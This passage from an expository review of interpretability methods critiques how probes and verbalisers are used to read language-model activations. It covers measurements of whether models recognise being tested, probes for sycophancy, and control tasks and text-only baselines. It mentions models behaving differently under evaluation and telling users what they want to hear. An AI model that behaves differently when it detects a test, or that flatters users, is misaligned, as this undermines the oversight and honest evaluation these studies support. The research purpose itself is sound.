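Using a thousand times as many items makes almost no difference, because the 46.6 term stays the same. Using ten pairs of framings cuts that term to 4.66. But with 400 items, no number of framings gets past 0.54, so a ranking would also need more items to meet the conventional standard of 0.80. Noël estimates that about nine pairs would be enough if models really differ as much as the published scores suggest. This estimate is optimistic, because treating the two halves of each pair as separate sources of error raises the requirement to 56 evaluation framings.

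These figures come from only four models and vary considerably between families. In the OLMo-2 family, the models accounted for 13% of the variance, and the coefficient for a single pair was 0.26, still far below 0.80. Ordinary benchmarks have a similar problem. *Measured or Real?* (2026) varied the setup of a science quiz and found that prompt wording explained 71% of the variation in one small model's accuracy, and the number of worked examples explained 73% in another's.

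The calculation also assumes that the framings all ask about one property. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* warns that a rewording which changes what is being measured is a new instrument. Noël's evaluation framings include a safety test by hostile testers and a public leaderboard, and a model might have reason to treat these differently. Some of the interaction would then be real information about the models, but it would still be wrong to use one framing as a measure of test awareness in general.

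### Scoring a direction that carries no information

A score above zero is not evidence of anything by itself, because the method takes the best of 24 to 36 layers and counts separation in either direction. Noël therefore measured how well a meaningless direction scores under the same rules. The prompts that Manek used are pairs in which the same question appears with opposite answers. Write *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ for the activations of the two versions of question *i*. The usual direction is the average of *a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ. The control flips the sign of each difference at random before averaging:

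$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i \in \{-1, +1\}$$

Here *n* is the number of questions. The resulting direction uses the same activations but no longer consistently points from deployment to test. (It adapts the control task, which uses arbitrary labels, to a method that trains no classifier.)

Noël ran the control on four models with two prompt layouts, because Manek's published code contained both and did not indicate which had produced the results. The meaningless directions scored 70% to 116% as high as the published ones. The published directions beat the control by two standard deviations under one layout in three models, but did not do so under both layouts in any model.

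A meaningless direction does so well partly because the two groups of items differ in so many ways that even a random direction will usually pick up some of the difference. The "test" items are artificial multiple-choice questions, and the "deployment" items are real requests from users. A baseline that only counted words separated them with an AUC of 0.993, using giveaways such as "choices" and "write". This AUC can't be compared directly with the probe's, because the baseline learned from the labels of these items and the probe did not.

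### Whether models represent tests at all

Noël draws a conclusion only about the measuring method and leaves open whether models represent being tested. Results from a faulty method are not evidence either way. Models can often recognise a test when asked, so it would not be surprising if their activations encoded whether they are being tested.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tried to separate the purpose of a prompt from its format in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A probe trained on benchmark questions and casual user requests seemed almost perfect. But when Devbunova had user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests, and it labelled none of the conversational test items as tests. A new probe trained on all four combinations of purpose and format labelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests as tests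 and labelled every conversational test item correctly.

This second probe shows that something other than format is decodable, but the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt's source dataset rather than its purpose. The conversational "test" items were opening lines from a dialogue dataset and contained no sign that they were tests, while the casual requests came from a different dataset.

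Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau offer somewhat better evidence in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). They built directions from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In all six models tested, the direction separated real conversations from items in an honesty benchmark, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer, and random directions did not explain the result. Steering along the direction also made models more likely to mention that they were being evaluated. But they used only one set of contrasting prompts, and the honesty items differ from real conversations in format as well as purpose.

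### Asking a model for its secret

Asking the model a question doesn't avoid the problem, because the question becomes part of the prompt, and as *Still no lie detector for LLMs* points out, a model can base its response on anything in the prompt. For example, asking whether a conversation is a test introduces the idea of testing. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses 17 direct questions of this kind and three indirect ones that rely on other cues. A commenter on the forum post *Concept poisoning* reports that one model, R1, labelled 70–80% of the real user prompts in a dataset as evaluations.

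In some cases the question may create the state it seems to reveal. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models play a guessing game. The model saw ten numbers, secretly chose one, and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which number the model had chosen, so as not to disturb the main game. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns, and at least once in every game. Luo and colleagues concluded that the model's internal goal drifts.

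Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the model may have had no goal to drift. Suppose a game begins with a prompt telling the model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". The text so far determines the model's state, so the model is in the same state after "DONE" in every game. If the experimenter then asks for the number and samples the answer at random from the model's probabilities, one game may produce a 3 and another a 7. The games were identical before the question, so the difference must have arisen in the answer. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of reading such an answer as a report of an earlier choice.

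The argument leaves open the possibility that the model settles on the same number in every game. If it did, its answers should mostly be that number. When Shkolnikov ran the game on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, the answers were spread over all ten options and changed from turn to turn, as Luo and colleagues had found. When the instructions instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, and the turn-to-turn changes almost disappeared.

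The second condition shows that the question can recover a secret when one exists. But that secret was easy to recover, because it was written in the prompt and the model could copy it. The experiment doesn't establish whether a model can choose a number and keep it without writing it down.

An experiment could settle this by making the games differ before the question, for example by shuffling the options. If the model chooses at "DONE", a decoder applied to the activations there should predict the later answer in new games better than a text-only baseline does. The answer should also stay the same when the question is reworded, and copying those activations into another game should transfer the answer. If the model chooses only when asked, the answer should vary with the wording and the copied activations should have little effect. Running games in which another player holds the secret,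 as Shkolnikov did, would also help, because the model's answers there can't be reports of its own choice.

An answer can take shape before a model states it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured this without questioning the model afterwards. They gave a small Qwen3 model simple arithmetic problems and had it write a few lines of working before a yes-or-no verdict. At each token they computed the answer margin, here the log-probability of a "yes" ending minus that of a "no" ending. On average, the margin settled on the eventual answer 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared, including in some cases where the answer was wrong.

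The researchers still supplied the two endings, so the margin measures a preference between those particular words. A linear readout of the margin from activations was also sensitive to the prompt. It correlated with the true margin at about 0.95 on the kind of prompt it was trained on, but only at about 0.4 on a prompt with different wording and line labels.

### Blinding a decoding study

In a decoding study, researchers can influence the result through choices they make after seeing some of the data, so the practical equivalent of blinding is to make those choices before seeing the results.

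Researchers should settle their prompts before scoring any model. They can write many framings, register them publicly in advance, and then report the score for every one. If they vary both the evaluation and the deployment framing, they should test all the combinations. *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024) also lists randomisation and counterbalancing among the standard controls against unintended cues. Here, counterbalancing would mean using each format equally often for tests and for deployment.

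The same discipline applies to the analysis, and Noël gives an unusually candid example of what can go wrong. One check measured how often a pair of framings gave a trend of the same sign on both halves of the test items. The result was 70%, below the threshold of 75%. Noël then restricted the check to the steepest quarter of the trends in the same data and set a new threshold of 90%, which those trends met. The published paper describes this episode and returns to the original threshold, applied to the correlation between the two halves.

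Someone who has not seen the probe should write the test set, working from a written definition of the property without access to the training prompts or any scores. Otherwise the test items may repeat patterns in the training set or avoid cases where the probe is known to fail. An independent author may also assume that tests are multiple-choice, so the definition should ask for tests that look like chats and requests that look like exam questions. A third person can keep the labels until the probe's scores are final.

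The layer should be chosen using only the training data. Chaudhary et al. and Manek both picked the best layer using the same 400 items on which they reported its score. Noël estimates that this selection accounts for about 30% of a typical score in Chaudhary et al. It inflated the scores of small and large models by similar amounts, so correcting for it lowered the correlation between score and model size only from 0.60 to 0.56.

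Claims about which layer is best are less reliable. Manek reported that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow, for example from 97% of the way through a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 3% of the way through a 32-billion-parameter one. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer ranged over 26% of the layers in the median model and 83% in the worst case.

Researchers should choose the word positions and the cut-off on the training data too, finalize the code, and then run the finished probe on the test set only once. Noël wrote 12 versions of the published procedure, all consistent with its description, and the differences between them accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other source. At one point in the project, changing the invisible characters that end each line of a file reversed the sign of a main result.

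## How much of the result the probe supplies

Choosing the prompts, layers and code in advance limits how much the researcher can influence the result, but a trained probe can still learn a distinction from its labels instead of finding it in the model.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes* uses a toy example to show how a probe can supply a distinction that the model doesn't make. The language has three parts of speech, but the model separates words into only two groups. If the activations also preserve which word is present, the probe can memorise each word's part of speech, including for words that the model groups together. This raises the probe's accuracy, and readers can't tell from the score that the model has only two groups.

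### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can memorise in this way. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. They build the control task as follows:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, in about the proportions in which the real tags occur.
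2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever its role in the sentence. If "run" draws "adjective", it counts as an adjective everywhere.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations, using the random tags as labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.

No language model can have learned these tags during its own training. The probe can score well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, and on words missing from its training sentences it can only guess. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

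$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which pass the activation through one or more layers of intermediate units and can therefore combine features in more complicated ways. They used activations from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
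|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost tied on real tags. But the large multilayer probe can also learn nearly any tag for nearly any word, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real tags. Hewitt and Liang looked for signs of memorisation in the errors. The multilayer probe often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, for plurals, perhaps because the probe itself had learned to combine "is a name" with "ends in s".

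However, selectivity also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations contribute nothing when the labels are random. To solve the control task, a probe has to identify the word, and some activations make that easier than others. Hewitt and Liang's figures support this. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy shows that the same linear probe learned 71.2% of the random tags from ELMo's first layer, 65.2% from its second, and 75.7% from an untrained version of the network.

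A control task also has to match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in another, so they were detecting more than position.

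### The data-processing argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between finding a structure and learning the task. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label *T* and an activation *R*:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

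*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, which is 1 bit if true and false are equally likely. *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor that sees the activation. Their argument then runs:

1. The model computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure.
2. By the data-processing inequality, a computation cannot add information about anything outside it. The activations therefore hold no more information about the label than the text does.
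3. Different texts produce different activations. Lists of real numbers are so much more numerous than sentences that an exact coincidence has a probability of zero.
4. In principle, then, someone could recover the text from the activations, so the activations hold no less information about the label than the text does.
5. The two amounts are equal, and the same holds for any other model that satisfies these premises.
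6. Better probes give better estimates of this amount. A perfect probe would therefore measure how far the text settles the label, and would reveal nothing about the model.

The first five steps are hard to fault if we ignore, as Pimentel and colleagues do, that computers round their numbers. The sixth depends on a probe that nobody has. In Pimentel and colleagues' experiments on part-of-speech tagging, probes extracted less information from the language model BERT than from fastText, an older system with one fixed list of numbers per word, in six of eleven languages. BERT's activations can't hold less information than the words alone, so the shortfall must come from imperfect probes and limited training data. Real probes measure how easily a particular decoder can extract the label, which differs between models. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and recommend that researchers define "ease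 of extraction" more rigorously.

The argument is also weaker for facts than for grammar. A predictor can tell that the sentence "Lima is in Peru" is true only if it already knows where Lima is, and the definition of mutual information assumes an ideal predictor that already has such facts. A real probe has to get them from its training labels or from the activations. If it learns from sentences about 100 cities and then succeeds on 100 different ones, the labels cannot have taught it where the new cities are. Unless the spelling of the names reveals the answers, something the model learned in its own training must have helped. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a probe for parts of speech or politeness, because a few thousand labelled examples can teach a probe those from scratch.

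### A scrambled copy of the text

If decodability alone earned credit for knowledge, a machine with no vocabulary, grammar or facts could earn it. The machine could turn each sentence into numbers and encrypt them with a fixed key. Anyone with the key could recover the exact sentence, but without the key the numbers would look random.

A decoder consisting of the key and a large language model could recover "Paris is in France" from the machine's output, work out that the sentence is true, and report the label. If it were right about 99% of new sentences, against 50% for guessing, truth would be decodable from the output. If decodability were enough for knowledge, the encryption machine would know geography, chemistry, law and whatever else the decoder could work out. Using a worse language model in the decoder would make the machine seem to know less, even though the machine had not changed.

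An ordinary probe is much weaker than this decoder and would score about 50% on the encrypted sentences. Verbalisers are closer to it in strength because they are language models with knowledge of their own. Researchers can avoid crediting the scrambled copy with knowledge by restricting the decoder, counting the effort it needs, or comparing its score with a suitable baseline.

### Restricting the decoder

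Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a similar example. Encrypted messages from an opponent contain the opponent's plans, in the sense that unlimited computation would reveal them, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the code. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set *V* of permitted predictors:

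$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

The term *H*_V(*Y* | ∅) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in *V* can achieve without seeing *X*, and *H*_V(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest with *X*. The penalty is the logarithmic one used in probe training. With base-2 logarithms and evenly split labels, the penalty for guessing is 1 bit per label. If the best linear probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.88, its penalty is 0.184 bits per label, so the activations hold about 0.82 bits of usable information per label for linear probes.

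If *V*, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information and the data-processing argument applies. With a smaller *V*, computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message makes its content usable to a human reader. A language model may similarly represent whether a sentence is true in a form that a linear probe can decode with a weighted sum of activations. Crediting the model rather than the probe then means that the model's computation made the information usable to the probe.

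A model can do some of the work of producing an answer without knowing the answer, just as a decryption device makes messages far more usable without understanding them. The amount of work credited to the model also depends on the choice of *V*, the family of probes allowed, and researchers have no neutral way to choose it.

### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, let the probe be complex but charge for it. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, and they ask how many bits she must send to give Bob the labels. In the version called online coding, she sends them in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and Alice uses it to compress the next block. The total length is:

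$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \text{cost}_2 + \text{cost}_3 + \dots + \text{cost}_B$$

*K* is the number of possible labels, *n*₁ is the size of the first block, and *B* is the number of blocks. Each later block adds the total penalty, again with base-2 logarithms, of a probe trained on all the earlier blocks and tested on that block's labels.

Suppose Alice has to send 1,000 true-or-false labels, which takes 1,000 bits without a probe. If a probe needs 100 examples before it can give each correct label a probability of 0.88, she sends the first 100 labels at one bit each and the other 900 at about 0.184 bits each, for a total of about 266 bits. If the probe needs 500 examples to reach the same probability, the total is about 592 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the labels in the second case fit the activations less naturally.

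Voita and Titov applied this to part-of-speech tagging in ELMo, with real and random tags. Layer 0 gives each word a fixed list of numbers, before the model takes context into account.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
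| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take far more bits to send. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Relying on accuracy led to the wrong conclusion for eight of them, while relying on description length, the number of bits needed, never did. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar lengths.

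Description length includes only what a probe learns during the transmission. Alice and Bob agree on the untrained probe beforehand, so it adds no bits to the total. If they agreed instead on a decoder that already contained the key and a language model, they could send the labels for the scrambled copy in very few bits. The method therefore works for probes that start from random weights but would need changes to assess a verbaliser.

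### What "linearly readable" means

Many researchers avoid these complications by using only linear probes. One reason is that linear probes are worse at memorising, which Hewitt and Liang's figures support. Another concerns the model itself. Its later layers begin by taking weighted sums of the numbers they receive, so if a weighted sum separates true sentences from false ones, a later layer could get at the distinction in a single step. (Ablation can test whether any layer actually does.)

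A linear probe's success establishes less about a model's knowledge than people often think. The word counts of a text are a list of numbers, as activations are, and the standard text classifier that runs on them is a linear probe. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that such a classifier detects positive and negative sentiment with an AUC of 0.83. A linear probe can therefore read sentiment from word counts, even though nobody credits word counts with understanding reviews.

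A linear probe's failure to find a property is weak evidence that the activations lack it. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word in a sentence each word depends on. A multilayer probe with default settings reached 93.9% accuracy, while its simpler counterpart reached 89.0%. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes similar work in several languages, in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones.

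Linear readability can arise by chance. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, draw on a mathematical result that a large enough collection of random features makes almost any smooth property linearly readable. They simulated this by passing points in a square through random waves and then through a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the points' coordinates almost perfectly, as it did from a trained network.

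Kutluozen and colleagues propose predicting the activations from the property, to measure how much of the variation in the activations the property explains. In the trained vision model DINOv3, the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes explained 18% of the variation, compared with 2% in an untrained copy. This test can be too strict, because a model that represents thousands of properties may devote little variation to each. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure underrates properties stored in low-variance directions. Their experiments covered only vision models.

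### Untrained networks

An untrained copy of a model has the same architecture but random weights, so running the same probe on the same text in both models isolates what training added.

A probe sometimes scores almost as well on untrained layers as on trained ones. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly when they replaced ELMo's context layers with untrained ones, compared with 97.2% for the trained first layer and 96.6% for the second. Description length, the number of bits needed to send the tags given a layer's output, separates trained from untrained layers more clearly. In Voita and Titov's experiments on a larger set of sentences, it was 192 kilobits for the trained first layer and 294 for a random one.

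Truth probes can pass this test easily. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. All four had an AUC of 1.0 with the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights, so they could not have built a truth direction from the labels alone. But a model learns in training which words usually appear together as well as which statements are true, and comparing trained with random weights can't show which of these the probes detect.

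The baseline also depends on the probe's settings. Kutluozen and colleagues' linear probe explained 88% of the variation in position using activations from the trained vision model and 33% using activations from the untrained copy. When they tuned the probe's penalty on large weights, the figure for the untrained copy rose to 66%. A researcher who tunes the probe only for the trained model will exaggerate what training added.

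Methods that use no labels need the same check. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. A language model then writes a description of each feature, and researchers score how well the description predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings the descriptions scored about equally well for the trained models and the random copies, especially when the models were larger. When they gave every occurrence of a word a new random list of numbers, the scores fell close to chance.

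The descriptions of features in the random networks were probably accurate but trivial. A random network still preserves information about which word it received, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few.

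Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with the autoencoders' features. This is evidence that such scores are a poor measure of what the autoencoder has learned. It does not show how much structure the language model has.

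### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline shows how much a probe gains from activations over what a particular classifier can get from the text. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with a classifier that used only word frequencies in the responses. In a Gemma model, the classifier had AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on two datasets, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe. In a Llama model, it was 0.03 to 0.08 below. The paper attributes the Llama gap to structure "not recoverable from text alone", but the model computes its activations from text. The gap shows only that word frequencies leave out some useful information, and a classifier that also used word order might close it.

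A weak baseline misses more for some properties than for others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a method that used activations detected sentiment with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for word counts. Phrases such as "not bad" explain part of the difference, because their meaning depends on how the words combine. A baseline trained on too few labels also makes the probe look better than it is. The word-count classifier for toxic language had an AUC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000.

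Some probe results clearly go beyond the surface of the text. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used activations to predict whether a model would endorse its answer, change it, and be right the second time. A baseline that used the length and wording of the question and answer had AUCs of only 0.564 to 0.585. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model only to the extent that it outperforms the strongest of several baselines, including one that always guesses the most common label.

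Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper limit. The floor is what a stated set of simple inputs can predict, and the ceiling is what the full input can predict. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg tested this on small transformers that learned to combine the results of simulated studies. On a new kind of data, the share of variance that a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data were less informative. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the representation was about as good as before. Garg also reanalysed four well-known claims that language models represent geography, the board in the game Othello, truth, and the demographics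 of their users. Some held up against a text-only floor, but the text itself largely explained the others.

### Another model's activations

The strictest text-only baseline uses another language model's activations on the same text. If they predict the label equally well, the probe's result is not specific to the model under study.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used this baseline to test whether models hold private information about their own accuracy. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations on the question or a different model's. On maths questions, the other models' activations worked just as well for all three models tested, and on factual questions they did so for two of the three.

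A tie of this kind has two possible explanations. The activations may reflect only how hard the question is. Or each model may have private information about its own success, but the models succeed on the same questions, so one model's information also predicts the other's results. The models did agree on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a new probe could have learned to detect the other model's success and predict the opposite.

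On these questions, a model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%, but had no consistent advantage on maths. The factual result is modest evidence that a model has information other models lack, and it would not have shown up in the full test set.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had reached a more negative conclusion by fine-tuning whole models instead of probing them. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct. When the answers were hidden, the two models did about equally well. The study did not separately analyze the questions on which the models disagreed, so it could have missed a small advantage of the kind Ashuach and colleagues found.

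Using a probe on another model as a baseline suits claims about a model's own state, such as whether it is about to make a mistake, but not claims about its knowledge of the world. If two models both represent that Lima is in Peru, a probe should work equally well on either, and equal performance would not be evidence that either model lacks that knowledge.

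## Decoders that answer in words

A verbaliser, unlike a probe, starts with general knowledge of its own. If it receives an activation from a text about Lima and answers "Peru", the activation may have encoded the country, or it may have encoded only the name "Lima" and the verbaliser supplied the country.

### Patchscopes and latent interpretation tuning

Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes in 2024. The method needs no training when the verbaliser is a copy of the target, which is the model under study. It works as follows:

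1. Run the target on a text and save the activation at the last token.
2. Give the verbaliser an unfinished prompt, such as "The name of the country is".
3. While the verbaliser processes this prompt, overwrite one of its own activations with the saved one.
4. Let the verbaliser finish the sentence, and treat what it writes as a description of the activation.

The usual test repeats steps 3 and 4 for every layer of the verbaliser, giving it one attempt per layer, and counts it as correct if any output contains the right answer.

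Latent interpretation tuning (LIT), from Alexander Pan and colleagues, trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations. The training data come from conversations in which an instruction determines the right answer. For example, a user tells an assistant to build a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The researchers save one layer's activations at every token, insert them into the verbaliser, and ask it how the assistant engages the user. They then adjust the verbaliser's weights to make the known answer more likely. After training, they can ask new questions about new activations.

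The question can also act as a cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained question-answering verbalisers of this kind and found that simple rewordings of the question changed the scores by up to 10%.

### The same questions without the activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalisers reveal anything that a reader of the target's input could not work out. Using six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations of verbalisers, they compared a verbaliser that received the target's activations with an ordinary copy of the same model that received only the original text and the question. The table gives the accuracy for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

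| Question | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| The country a food comes from | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's position | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| The company behind a product | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A star's constellation | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With a second model, Ministral, LIT averaged 0.61 and the text-only condition 0.68.

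LIT beat the text-only condition on both questions about athletes, by more than chance would explain. However, the scoring covered only the first 20 tokens of each answer. LIT is trained to give short answers, while an ordinary model may not have reached its answer by then, so brevity could account for the difference.

Despite the tie, LIT must have got at least the name of the country or athlete from the activations, because it never saw the text. But the name would have been enough to answer the questions, because the verbaliser had the same knowledge of currencies and sports as the target. These questions therefore can't show whether an answer came from the target's knowledge or the verbaliser's.

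Li and colleagues tested whether the activations preserve enough of the text for this explanation to work. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from the target's activations at layer 15. They gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama 3, which had no access to the activations. With activations from every token, this procedure averaged 0.64, the same as with the original text.

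A single activation preserves less. The best reconstructions from one token led to an average of about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. But the Patchscopes figure came from many attempts, and it fell to about 0.10 when Li and colleagues restricted the method to one layer of the target and one layer of the verbaliser.

These results show that a verbaliser could achieve the published scores just by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge, but they don't establish that verbalisers work this way. To test that, Li and colleagues needed facts that only one of the two models knew.

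### When the two models know different things

Li and colleagues invented people and gave each one a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the target on biographies and interviews about these people, but not the verbaliser. In one version of the data, the attributes matched the stereotypes that a name suggests. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. In a fantasy version, the attributes were invented as well as the people. The averages over the six attributes were:

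| Data the target learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes match the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Attributes invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT named the right country 72% of the time when it matched the name and 3% of the time after shuffling. After shuffling, Patchscopes kept some accuracy, mostly on sports and board games. Those topics have few likely answers, and many attempts make a lucky hit more probable.

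When the activations came from a target that had learned the shuffled facts but never the original ones, the verbaliser's answers still matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones. The verbaliser was apparently recovering the name and guessing from it.

The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence, because the verbaliser had never encountered the invented answers and would have had to spell them out from the activation alone. Li and colleagues also trained verbalisers on the fantasy facts, using a larger set of 200 people with at most ten possible answers per attribute. When both the target and the verbaliser had learned these facts, LIT averaged 0.24 and Patchscopes 0.35. When only the verbaliser had learned them, LIT averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. The scores did not fall when the target lacked the knowledge, which is good evidence that the answers came from the verbaliser,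 though some were probably lucky guesses among the ten options.

The activations may not have contained much for a verbaliser to find. A linear probe trained on 160 of the people averaged only 0.25 accuracy on the other 40, where guessing among ten equally common answers would give 0.10. A model can know someone's favourite drink but retrieve it only when a question calls for it, in which case even a perfect verbaliser would often fail.

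Li and colleagues used only models with about 8 billion parameters, and the verbaliser was nearly always a copy of the target. When they passed Llama 3's activations to a LIT verbaliser built on Ministral, accuracy on the six factual questions fell to between 0.00 and 0.20, so it is difficult to use a verbaliser whose knowledge differs from the target's.

### Who is typing?

Psychologists faced the same question about authorship in facilitated communication, in which a facilitator physically supports a person with a disability while that person types. In 1993, Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz tested who was producing the words. *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, by Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, describes how a T-shaped screen let the experimenters show one picture to the person typing and another to the facilitator.

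The clients named pictures by typing without help, with help from a facilitator who had not seen the picture, or with help from a facilitator who saw either the same picture or a different one. They could not do the task without help. When the client and facilitator saw different pictures, the only correct labels were for the facilitator's picture. The facilitators were choosing the words without knowing it. Saloviita and colleagues cite reports that facilitators are surprised when they see evidence of this.

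The trials with different pictures are more informative than those in which the facilitator saw nothing. If a client fails with an uninformed facilitator, the cause could be nervousness or poor support. But if the client saw a key, the facilitator saw a cup, and the typed word is "cup", the facilitator was the author. Li and colleagues' shuffled facts work the same way, because the target's knowledge and the verbaliser's guess lead to different answers.

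The 1993 experiment showed who wrote the labels but not what the clients knew, since a person can recognise a key without being able to type the word. Similarly, the verbalisers' failure to convey the facts about the invented people did not mean that the target lacked them. The target had learned those facts and could state them when asked.

For future tests, Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs that the target and the verbaliser would answer differently. If the verbaliser switches to the target's answer when given the target's activations, that is evidence that it reads them. A control should use activations from another model that doesn't share the target's answer, in case any unfamiliar input makes the verbaliser change its answer.

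### How a natural language autoencoder works

LIT learns from questions with known answers, but researchers don't have such answers for most of what a model might represent. In May 2026 Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a method that doesn't need them. An autoencoder compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Here the input is an activation and the code is a passage of English.

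1. The target processes a text, and the researchers save one activation *h* from a middle-to-late layer.
2. The verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the target, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. A placeholder in the prompt holds *h*, rescaled, where a word's list of numbers would normally go.
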